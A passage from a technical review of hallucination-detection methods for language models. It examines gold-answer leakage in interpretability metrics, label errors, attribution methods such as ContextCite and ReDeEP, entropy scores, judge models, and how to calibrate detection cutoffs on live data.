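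If a probe does no better than this baseline, its AUROC is no evidence that the model's internals add anything. The probe might still reach the same AUROC using different information. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on nine models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. For example, a false answer might begin with "No" or "Never" and include a hedge. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

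They also cleaned TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that most reinforced the clues, then trained the classifiers on the remaining pairs. Llama's accuracy on the new pairs rose to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. On another 131 pairs written without attention to style, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine. The classifiers had therefore learned some of the benchmark's style along with whatever they learned about truth. The researchers note that a negation is often the right answer to a question about a misconception, so relying on negations is sometimes legitimate.

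### The answer-only audit

A text-only baseline replaces the probe. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, instead keep a probe on the model's internals and change what the model reads. They feed the model prewritten answers under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Answer only | the answer |
| Question and answer | the question, then the answer |
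| Full input | the question, the retrieved context, then the answer |

A probe for grounding should do much better with the full input than with the answer alone, because no one can tell whether a document supports an answer without seeing the document. If the probe does nearly as well with only the answer, it may be detecting something else.

The AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a score detects bad answers. Lowering the cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. In the four-case example, ranking the answers by one minus the output's probability gave the order bad, good, bad, good. Precision was 1 at the first bad answer and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is their average, about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one scores about b, the share of answers that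 are bad, rather than a fixed 0.5.

The share of the signal that the answer alone provides is therefore

(AUPRC with the answer only − b) / (AUPRC with the full input − b)

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe of how hidden states change had an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input and kept 80.6% of its above-chance AUPRC when given only the answer. If half the answers were bad, chance would be 0.5 and the answer-only AUPRC would be about 0.88. *Beyond Binary Detection* reports that PHANTOM's questions come from passages of about 500 tokens in four types of US securities filing, so the correct answers should depend heavily on the documents.

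The result was more extreme on a test set whose false answers Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the question, the context and the correct answer. There, the answer alone did almost as well as the full input. On TruthfulQA, which has human-written answers, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently.

The audit had two controls. One shuffled the labels. The other, called "hash-answer", presumably replaced each answer with a meaningless code, which would remove the wording but preserve any leak elsewhere in the experiment. Magata and Shimomura conclude that the signal comes from the natural wording of the answers rather than a simple leak.

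Some of the 80.6% may come from something other than style. A model may have learned in training that a statement in an answer is false, and a probe could detect that without the context. A text-only classifier on the same answers would help separate this effect from style. The context may also contribute more than 19.4%, because a probe with the full input could use it to find some of the same errors. The audit does establish that a score of 0.97 is weak evidence of a check against the documents. The probe itself doesn't need the gold answer.

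Other tests remove or change different parts of the input. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (2025) estimates how much of a detector's performance comes from the question, since a detector can do well just by recognizing the kinds of questions models get wrong. It concludes that existing detectors rely heavily on such shortcuts, which don't carry over to other domains.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu et al., 2026) tests detectors that score a model's written reasoning. One test replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, and the other removes the steps that announce the answer. If a flawed argument scores well once its final answer is corrected, the detector is judging the answer rather than the reasoning. The first test needs the correct answer, but the detector can run without it.

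### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels can also inflate an AUROC, even if the detector never uses the gold answer. *The Illusion of Progress* examines a common automatic labeling method that marks an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words the answer shares, in order, with the gold answer, and penalizes extra words.

Suppose the gold answer is "Canberra" and a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. ROUGE-L combines them as

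2 × (1/6) × 1 / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

and the program labels a correct answer as a hallucination. A reply of just "Canberra" would score 1. Length therefore affects the label, and a detector that responds to length will look better than it is.

The researchers compared these labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was factually correct. The judge agreed with human annotators far better than ROUGE did on 200 answers, though the sample was chosen to include cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. The researchers computed AUROCs with both sets of labels for six detectors, two models and three datasets. The AUROC was lower with the judge's labels in 28 of the 36 comparisons and higher in the other eight.

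The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, losing most of the detector's margin over guessing. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it calculates that figure by dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.

The researchers also tested answer length as a detector, using the judge's labels. These are average AUROCs over the three datasets, with examples of the expected answer format in the prompt:

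| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in their length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For each model, at least one length score beat Eigenscore, the measure INSIDE uses. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Semantic entropy narrowly beat all three length scores on both models.

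None of these detectors takes the gold answer as an input, so all of them would pass the corruption test. The 45.9% result concerns labels and doesn't show how much worse a metric performs without the gold answer.

### How common the dependence is

No one appears to have published a systematic count of how many interpretability metrics need the correct answer. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hallucination metric on 37 language models and measured how well the metrics agree with people and with each other. Some of these metrics compare an output with a reference answer, but the study did not count how many require one. Namjoo and colleagues audited datasets rather than metrics.

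None of the 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* needs the reference answer, which is mildly reassuring about well-known methods. But the benchmark doesn't give a rate of dependence either. Li and colleagues chose representative methods that they could implement, and they defined a detector as a function of the input and the response, which excludes any method that needs the reference answer.

The table below classifies the main cases discussed so far. For contrast, the last row lists three detectors that use the ground truth only through the labels. One of them, *ReDeEP* (2024), studies how a model uses the retrieved context and its own stored knowledge.

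| Work | Where the truth enters | Needed for a new case? | Disclosed? | Presented as a detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jethani and colleagues; Bousselham and colleagues: attribution for the true label | target | yes | yes | no |
| Captum's image tutorial | target | yes | in the code | no |
| Dai and colleagues: knowledge neurons | target | yes | yes | no |
| Zhang and Nanda: logit difference | two targets | yes | yes | no |
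| Yeom and colleagues: probability of the correct answer | target | yes | yes | no |
| Jiang and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Ruscio and Thompson: traces of the correct token | target | yes | yes | no |
| GGA: path reliance and semantic alignment | evidence and prompt | yes | only in the preprocessing steps | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues; Peng and colleagues; Hu and colleagues: attention to a gold box | evidence | yes | yes | no |
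| Veikherman and colleagues: evidence in image tokens | evidence and target | yes | yes | no |
| Orgad and colleagues: probe at the exact answer | place where the model is read | as tested, but a language model can find the place instead | yes | yes |
| Hajji and colleagues: tuned mixing weight | settings | no | yes | yes |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu: DRIFT on HaluEval | input text | no, unless the prompt contains both answers | yes | yes |
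| Semantic entropy; *ReDeEP*; *The Detectability Gap* | labels only | no | yes | yes |

Most of the answer-dependent scores are openly described as diagnostics, which is a proper use of the gold answer. GGA is the only entry presented as a detector that needs the gold answer for every new case without this requirement being stated plainly.

This doesn't give a rate of one in 13, or of one in however many papers the rows contain. The papers were chosen because they illustrate a way for the correct answer to enter a score, which makes the dependence look more common than it is. The table would also miss papers in which the dependence is well hidden, which makes it look less common, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

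Estimating how common the dependence is would require a defined population, such as every paper at certain conferences in one year that proposes an error detector based on a model's internals. Researchers would draw a random sample, run the corruption test on the released code, and have two people read the method if no code was released. If 10 of 100 sampled papers showed the dependence, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5% to 18%.

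### Which drops measure the dependence

To measure how much the gold answer inflates a detector's AUROC, an experiment has to keep the detector, the responses and the labels the same and change only whether the score can use the gold answer. The published comparisons mostly change something else:

| Comparison | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousselham and colleagues: heatmaps for the true and the predicted class | mostly up to two points, but 13 for Grad-CAM | only the class, but the test measures heatmaps, not error detection |
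| Jethani and colleagues: attribution for the true label against the full input | many curves above the full-input line | the visible features, along with the surrogate's errors |
| Orgad and colleagues against Luo and colleagues: exact-answer probe on TriviaQA | 0.82 to 0.776 | how the answer was found, but also the amount of training data |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu: DRIFT on supplied and on live HaluEval answers | 0.96 to 0.62 | who wrote the answers, and so the style and the kinds of error |
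| Magata and Shimomura: full input against the answer only | 80.6% of the signal remained | what the model read; neither score needs the gold answer |
| *The Illusion of Progress*: word overlap against a judge | 0.852 to 0.584 | only the labels; neither score needs the gold answer |

The heatmap comparison isolates the dependence best, since it changes only the class and includes a control method that doesn't use a class. No comparison in the table does the same for a hallucination detector. GGA would be the obvious detector to test this way, but its developers published no results with an ordinary retriever. Its path score was also close to chance even with the gold path, so it could not have fallen much without it.

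## Metrics that use only the output, the context and the model

An error detector for a running system has to work without the gold answer. Published methods instead use the model's own response, all the retrieved material, the model's uncertainty or another model's judgment. Each of these substitutes leaves some errors undetected, as do earlier ones such as SHAP-KL, attention maps that need no gold box, and language models that locate the answer tokens themselves.

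### Explaining the response the model gave

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure how much each sentence of the context contributed to a response. Their program works in five steps:

1. The model answers a question from the full context, and the program saves the response.
2. The program removes a random set of sentences. Every possible set is equally likely.
3. It computes the probability p that the model would give exactly the same response from the shortened context.
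4. It converts p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear fit better than a probability between 0 and 1.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

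ContextCite attributes the model's own response, so it doesn't need a gold answer. Its main test doesn't need one either, since it removes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the response's log-probability falls. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, text similarity or removing one sentence at a time. Attention did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so detectors that rely on attention alone may be unreliable for some models.

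### A three-sentence example

In the earlier banking example, a model put the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when it was 5.00%. Suppose the context consisted of these three sentences:

- A: "The policy rate is now 5.00%."
- B: "The policy rate was 4.25% last winter."
- C: "The bank announces its decisions on a fixed schedule."

With three sentences, there are only eight possible contexts, so the program can try them all. The probabilities here are invented:

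| Sentences kept | Probability of "4.25%" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.525 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.500 | 0.0 |
| B, C | 0.750 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.731 | 1.0 |
| A, C | 0.020 | −3.9 |
| A | 0.018 | −4.0 |
| C | 0.052 | −2.9 |
| none | 0.047 | −3.0 |

Because the table covers every combination, an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight equal to the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. The weight is 0.55 − (−3.45) = 4.0 for B, −1.0 for A and 0.1 for C. A LASSO penalty that moves each weight 0.2 toward zero leaves 3.8 for B, −0.8 for A and 0 for C.

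The wrong answer therefore came from B, and a user who reads B will notice "last winter". But the weights don't show that the answer is wrong, because they would be the same if A were a misprint and the rate were 4.25%. Tracing "5.00%" instead would give A the large weight, but someone would have to know that 5.00% was correct.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use attribution to detect incorrect statements. They give the model only the sentences with the highest attribution scores and ask it whether its statement is correct. The detector's score is the probability of "yes". For Llama-3-8B's answers to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this score predicted correctness substantially better than asking the same question with the full context. The detector can run in deployment, but showing only the top sentences can hide contrary evidence. In the banking example, it would hide A, the sentence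 that contradicts the answer.

Attributing a response to its context also can't show what the response left out. Suppose a summary of a patient's record omits a penicillin allergy. Every sentence of the summary may trace correctly to the record, and the allergy gets a low weight, just like the details the summary was right to omit.

### Citations tested by removal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply the removal test to citations that a model writes itself. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, they compute

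reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. In the banking example, citing B for "4.25%" gives a reward of ln 0.731 − ln 0.020 = 3.6, while citing A gives ln 0.018 − ln 0.750 = −3.7. The reward is higher for the actual source of the answer, even though the answer is wrong.

A program can sample ten citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward, or use the rewards to train the model to cite better. LongBench-Cite consists of five long-document tasks in which GPT-4o judges whether the citations support the statements. On this benchmark, selection alone raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, and training followed by selection raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 removals per statement, but it was run on a different model and measures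 what caused a statement rather than what supports it.

Computing the reward requires no gold answers or annotated citations, although the starting model had already been trained on annotated citations. Chuang and colleagues also tried a starting model trained on ContextCite's output instead, and its F1 rose from 65.7 to 71.5. The citations with the highest rewards tended to be longer, so a model could learn just to cite more text. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs.

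### Retrieved text without a gold passage

*ReDeEP* estimates how much a response draws on the retrieved text and how much on knowledge stored in the model. It uses all the retrieved text and does not need the relevant passage to be marked, whereas GGA, the knowledge-graph detector, needs the path to the gold answer.

The external context score (ECS) is computed for each attention head. For each response token n, the program takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final-layer vectors into a vector e. With x_n as the response token's own final-layer vector,

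ECS = cos(e, x_n), averaged over the response tokens

A high ECS means that the response resembles the text the head attended to.

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much each feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The program applies the logit lens just before and just after the network and compares the two lists of token probabilities:

PKS = JSD(p_before, p_after), averaged over the response tokens

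The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric version of the KL divergence and is zero when the lists are identical. The researchers interpret a large change as stored knowledge entering the response.

ReDeEP compares truthful and hallucinated responses from RAGTruth's training data, using Llama-2-7B. The average external context score (ECS) was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, while the parametric knowledge score (PKS) of the later layers was higher for hallucinated ones. ReDeEP uses the hallucination labels to identify the feed-forward networks whose scores correlate with hallucination. The detector can then score a new response without a label.

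ReDeEP assumes that the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. If a document is false, a response that repeats it can have a high ECS and a low PKS and pass as reliable. A model that corrects the document from its own knowledge can look like it is hallucinating.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that ReDeEP is impractical for long documents because it has to store full attention matrices, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. In a test on 645 responses, the researchers gave an uninformative score of 0.5 to those that ReDeEP couldn't process.

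### Successors to ReDeEP

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, argue that sources other than retrieved text and stored knowledge also matter. They divide the probability of each token the model produced among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier response, the current token, the feed-forward networks, the initial embedding and the final normalization. Each component's share is how much it changes the token's logit-lens probability, and these changes add up to the final probability. They divide attention's share further according to which inputs receive the attention.

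The program then averages the shares by part of speech, because stored knowledge is a normal source for "the" but may be suspicious for a name. This gives 126 features for a classifier trained on labeled responses. The classifier has to be fitted to each model. A large share from the final normalization for numbers indicated hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a faithful response in Llama-2-13B.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, look for citations that don't support the statements they accompany. They read the model at the digit in a marker such as "[Source: 1]", which a program can find without a gold answer. They use four scores:

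- how similar the citation's internal vector is to the source text it attends to
- how much attention goes to the first token of the input
- how large a change the feed-forward network makes
- whether that change points in the same direction as the attention module's

Correct citations generally came with larger feed-forward changes, so heavy use of stored knowledge isn't always a warning sign. A model may cite more reliably when its own knowledge agrees with the source.

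In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audit summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. For each token of a summary, they average the attention over all layers and heads, add it up within each source sentence and keep the highest total. A summary sentence gets a low score if its tokens spread their attention thinly over the source. The method doesn't require training a classifier.

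Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, use a small model to read responses from any other model, including ones whose internals are inaccessible. A classifier combines 18 kinds of signal, mainly from the small model's attention to the source document. Here are the AUROCs for these methods:

| Method and data | Model whose internals the method reads | AUROC | ReDeEP or its scores |
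|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.787 | 0.746 |
| Lu and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.868 | 0.824 |
| Lu and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.821 | 0.729 |
| Lu and colleagues, RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.910 | not tested |
| Dassen and colleagues, citations in reports | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.715 | 0.668 |
| Dassen and colleagues, citations in reports | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.536 |
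| Yan and colleagues, clinical summaries | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.767 | not tested |
| Yan and colleagues, clinical summaries | Qwen3-8B | 0.586 | not tested |
| Singh and colleagues, RAGTruth | seven readers, 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | 0.814 to 0.836 | 0.733 |

All of these methods can score a new response without a gold answer or gold evidence, but some of the comparisons need care. The largest gap, 0.737 for the four new scores against 0.536 for ReDeEP's, comes from logistic regression. With another kind of classifier on the same citations, the gap narrows to 0.736 against 0.613. Lu and colleagues also report results on a second dataset, Dolly, but one baseline's "AUC" there is −0.0089. An AUROC can't be negative, so at least some of the Dolly figures must be wrong or measure something else.

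Yan and colleagues used labels to choose how to combine token scores into a sentence score. They chose the average for HuatuoGPT, a model trained on medical data, and the maximum for Qwen3-8B, because these gave the best AUROCs. With the average for both, Qwen's AUROC would have been 0.518, close to guessing. With the maximum for both, HuatuoGPT's would have been 0.727. Comparing each sentence's text with the source using a separate embedding model gave AUROCs of 0.764 for HuatuoGPT and 0.697 for Qwen, so attention gave little or no advantage in accuracy.

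The methods also differ in how much extra computation they need. Extracting the features in *TPA* took about 20 seconds per response on a data-center graphics processor, while Yan and colleagues' method uses attention weights that the model computes anyway.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed ECS and PKS with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a classifier to detect unsupported answers about financial reports. They report F1 rather than AUROC, and it was 74.7% on Qwen's own answers and 75.4% on answers from the larger GPT-4.1 mini. The classifier caught 89.8% of Qwen's unsupported answers and 94.0% of GPT-4.1 mini's, but more than a third of its warnings were false. The labels came from an existing detector, and the researchers dropped responses if neither of two language-model judges agreed with it. This left 1,852 of about 3,000 responses and may have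 removed many of the hardest cases.

An AUROC doesn't show how many warnings will be false, since that also depends on how common errors are. Dassen and colleagues found that 107 of 572 citations from the 8-billion-parameter model, or 19%, were unsupported. With logistic regression, their detector caught 69% of these, but only 33% of its warnings were correct.

In the clinical study, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of faithful ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. About 82% of the withheld sentences were therefore unfaithful, compared with 38.3% of all sentences. Yet 27.4% of the remaining sentences were unfaithful, and these made up more than half of all the unfaithful sentences in the original summaries.

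### Uncertainty without a target token

A score can measure how spread out the model's token probabilities are without looking up any particular token. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over the tokens v

which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely.

*TriLens* computes this entropy at three points in every layer: the attention module's output, the feed-forward network's output and the residual stream. It uses the logit lens to turn the activations at each point into token probabilities. A 28-layer model therefore gives 84 entropy values, which a small neural network trained on labeled answers combines into a score. The method needs only one pass through the model and no repeated sampling.

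On four question-answering datasets and three models, the AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. It was higher than the AUROCs of six other detectors in 11 of the 12 dataset-model combinations. Using all three entropies was better than using only the residual stream's entropy in every combination. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another still averaged an AUROC of 0.848.

These figures may not carry over to a model's own errors. The researchers gave the models the answers to be scored instead of having the models generate them, and one of the four datasets was HaluEval, where answer length alone is an excellent detector of bad answers. None of the six competing methods was a text-only classifier, which could have shown how much of the result came from wording. Half the answers in each dataset were bad, which doesn't itself affect the AUROC but would make warnings look more accurate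 than they would be where errors are rare.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a simpler measure on answers that models wrote themselves. They take the first token with actual content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", and compute the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at that position. First-token confidence is

φ = 1 − H / ln 100

after they rescale the 100 probabilities to sum to 1. It is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

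In the earlier example, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.55, "Canberra" 0.30 and everything else 0.15. If a single token had the remaining 0.15, H would be 0.97 and φ would be 0.79. Swapping the two cities' probabilities would change the model's answer from wrong to right but leave φ at 0.79. The score therefore doesn't need the gold answer, but it also can't detect a confident error. If "Sydney" had 0.97 and one other token had 0.03, φ would be 0.97 even though Sydney is wrong.

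The researchers compared this score with semantic agreement, which samples ten more answers and measures how many have the same meaning as the original. They used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and three models with seven to eight billion parameters. These are average AUROCs over the three models:

| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 | 1 |
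| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 | 11 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 1 |

First-token confidence did statistically significantly better than semantic agreement in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as comparable. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. First-token confidence therefore seems to contain most of the same information as semantic agreement, while requiring about one-eleventh as much generation and no second model to compare meanings.

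This result applies to short answers given without retrieved documents. If a model begins its answer with "The capital of Australia is", the first content word may be "capital", and certainty about that word reveals little about the city. On sentence-length answers, Yeom and colleagues found that the probability of the emitted token was only slightly better than guessing.

Sampling doesn't solve the problem of confident errors either, as *The Detectability Gap* showed for repeated wrong answers. Gabriel and Wang recommend their score as a low-compute first check, followed by retrieval, verification or human review.

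### A judge in place of the missing label

Another model can estimate the label directly. Joren and colleagues ask a judge model whether the retrieved context is sufficient, meaning it supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

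As a judge given only the question and the context, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right in 107 of the 115 cases described earlier (93%), more often than two methods that had the gold answer. The test was small, so this result is consistent with a true accuracy between about 87% and 96%.

One of those two methods, the entailment model, did worse because it checks whether the context supports the gold answer, rather than whether the context is sufficient. A context can support a plausible answer that differs from the gold one, for instance if it describes another person with the same name. Of the contexts the entailment model labeled sufficient, 93.8% were sufficient, about the same share as for Gemini. But it identified only 72.6% of the sufficient contexts, while Gemini identified 93.5%.

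An answer based on a sufficient context can still be false, because the definition of sufficiency allows the context to contain false information, and a model can misinterpret even an accurate context. A system also should not reject every answer based on an insufficient context, since the models tested still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance, and others required only a fact already stored in the model.

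Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence. A logistic regression fitted to labeled answers estimates the chance of a hallucination, and the system declines to answer if the estimate is too high. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The verdict didn't help Gemma on Musique, whose questions require several facts, because its fitted weight there was zero.

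Later work gives more evidence of judges' errors. Tan and colleagues asked language models whether answers were faithful to the financial reports they were based on. This is the share of unfaithful answers that each judge caught:

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.4% | 18.1% |

All three missed far more of the stronger model's errors, perhaps because those errors were subtler. Newer judges may do better. Other models produced the labels, so some of the misses may also be labeling errors.

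A comparison with human labels avoids that problem. Lu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 450 RAGTruth responses, and it agreed with the human labels 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. Dassen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.68 between their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, and human assessors.

The judge's errors also affect how other detectors are evaluated. Dassen et al. and Yan et al. labeled their data with language models, so their AUROCs partly measure a detector's agreement with the judge rather than its accuracy.

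### Setting a cutoff from live answers

A system that uses any of these scores to decide when to withhold an answer needs a cutoff. Gabriel and Wang advise calibrating the cutoff for the domain where the system will run, because a value that works on a benchmark may not work elsewhere.

For example, Singh and colleagues' general classifier had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.82 on held-out responses from RAGTruth, which supplied part of its training data, but only 0.73 to 0.77 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten tasks kept out of training. On those tasks, six to nine signals reversed direction, depending on the model that read the text, so values that had indicated errors now indicated correct answers. The researchers blame document length, since they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000.

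A small sample of labeled answers from live use can reveal such problems. Suppose a bank's system gives 10,000 answers in a week, and a provisional cutoff flags 2,000 of them. The bank draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers at random and has its staff look up the truth. The numbers here are invented:

| | Answers | Labeled | Bad among the labeled | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
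| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 400 |

The detector catches an estimated 1,000 of 1,400 bad answers, or 71%. Counting the labeled cases without weighting them would give 100 of 110, or 91%. That is too high because each unflagged answer in the sample represents 40 answers and each flagged one represents only 10. If the staff had labeled only flagged answers, they would have learned nothing about the estimated 400 bad answers the detector missed.

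The estimate is still rough. Finding 10 bad answers in 200 is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 9%, so the detector could be catching from about 58% to 82% of the errors. Labeling more answers from the unflagged group would narrow this range most.

The bank can repeat the calculation for other cutoffs, using the same weights of 10 and 40. If it wants no more than 3% bad answers among those that reach customers, it lowers the cutoff until the estimate falls from 5% to 3%. It should then check the new cutoff on a fresh sample, because a cutoff chosen on one set of cases tends to look slightly too good on that set.

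This procedure uses gold answers only for the sampled cases, so the detector can still score a new answer without one. The staff need to check the truth independently of the retrieved documents, because otherwise an answer that faithfully repeats a false document will pass both their check and the detector's. A good sample also gives an estimate of how many confident errors and false documents the detector misses, although it can't identify them outside the sample.

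Some drift, or change over time, can be detected without labels. If the share of flagged answers rises from 20% to 30%, the questions, the documents or the model may have changed. A steady share is less informative, because the scores can keep the same distribution while becoming worse at separating good answers from bad ones.

Detecting that kind of drift requires new labels at regular intervals and after every change to the model or the search system. Small samples will miss moderate changes. If the bank found 10 bad answers among 200 unflagged ones in one month and 20 among 200 in the next, it would need more labels before concluding that the error rate had changed, because a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time even if the rate had stayed the same.
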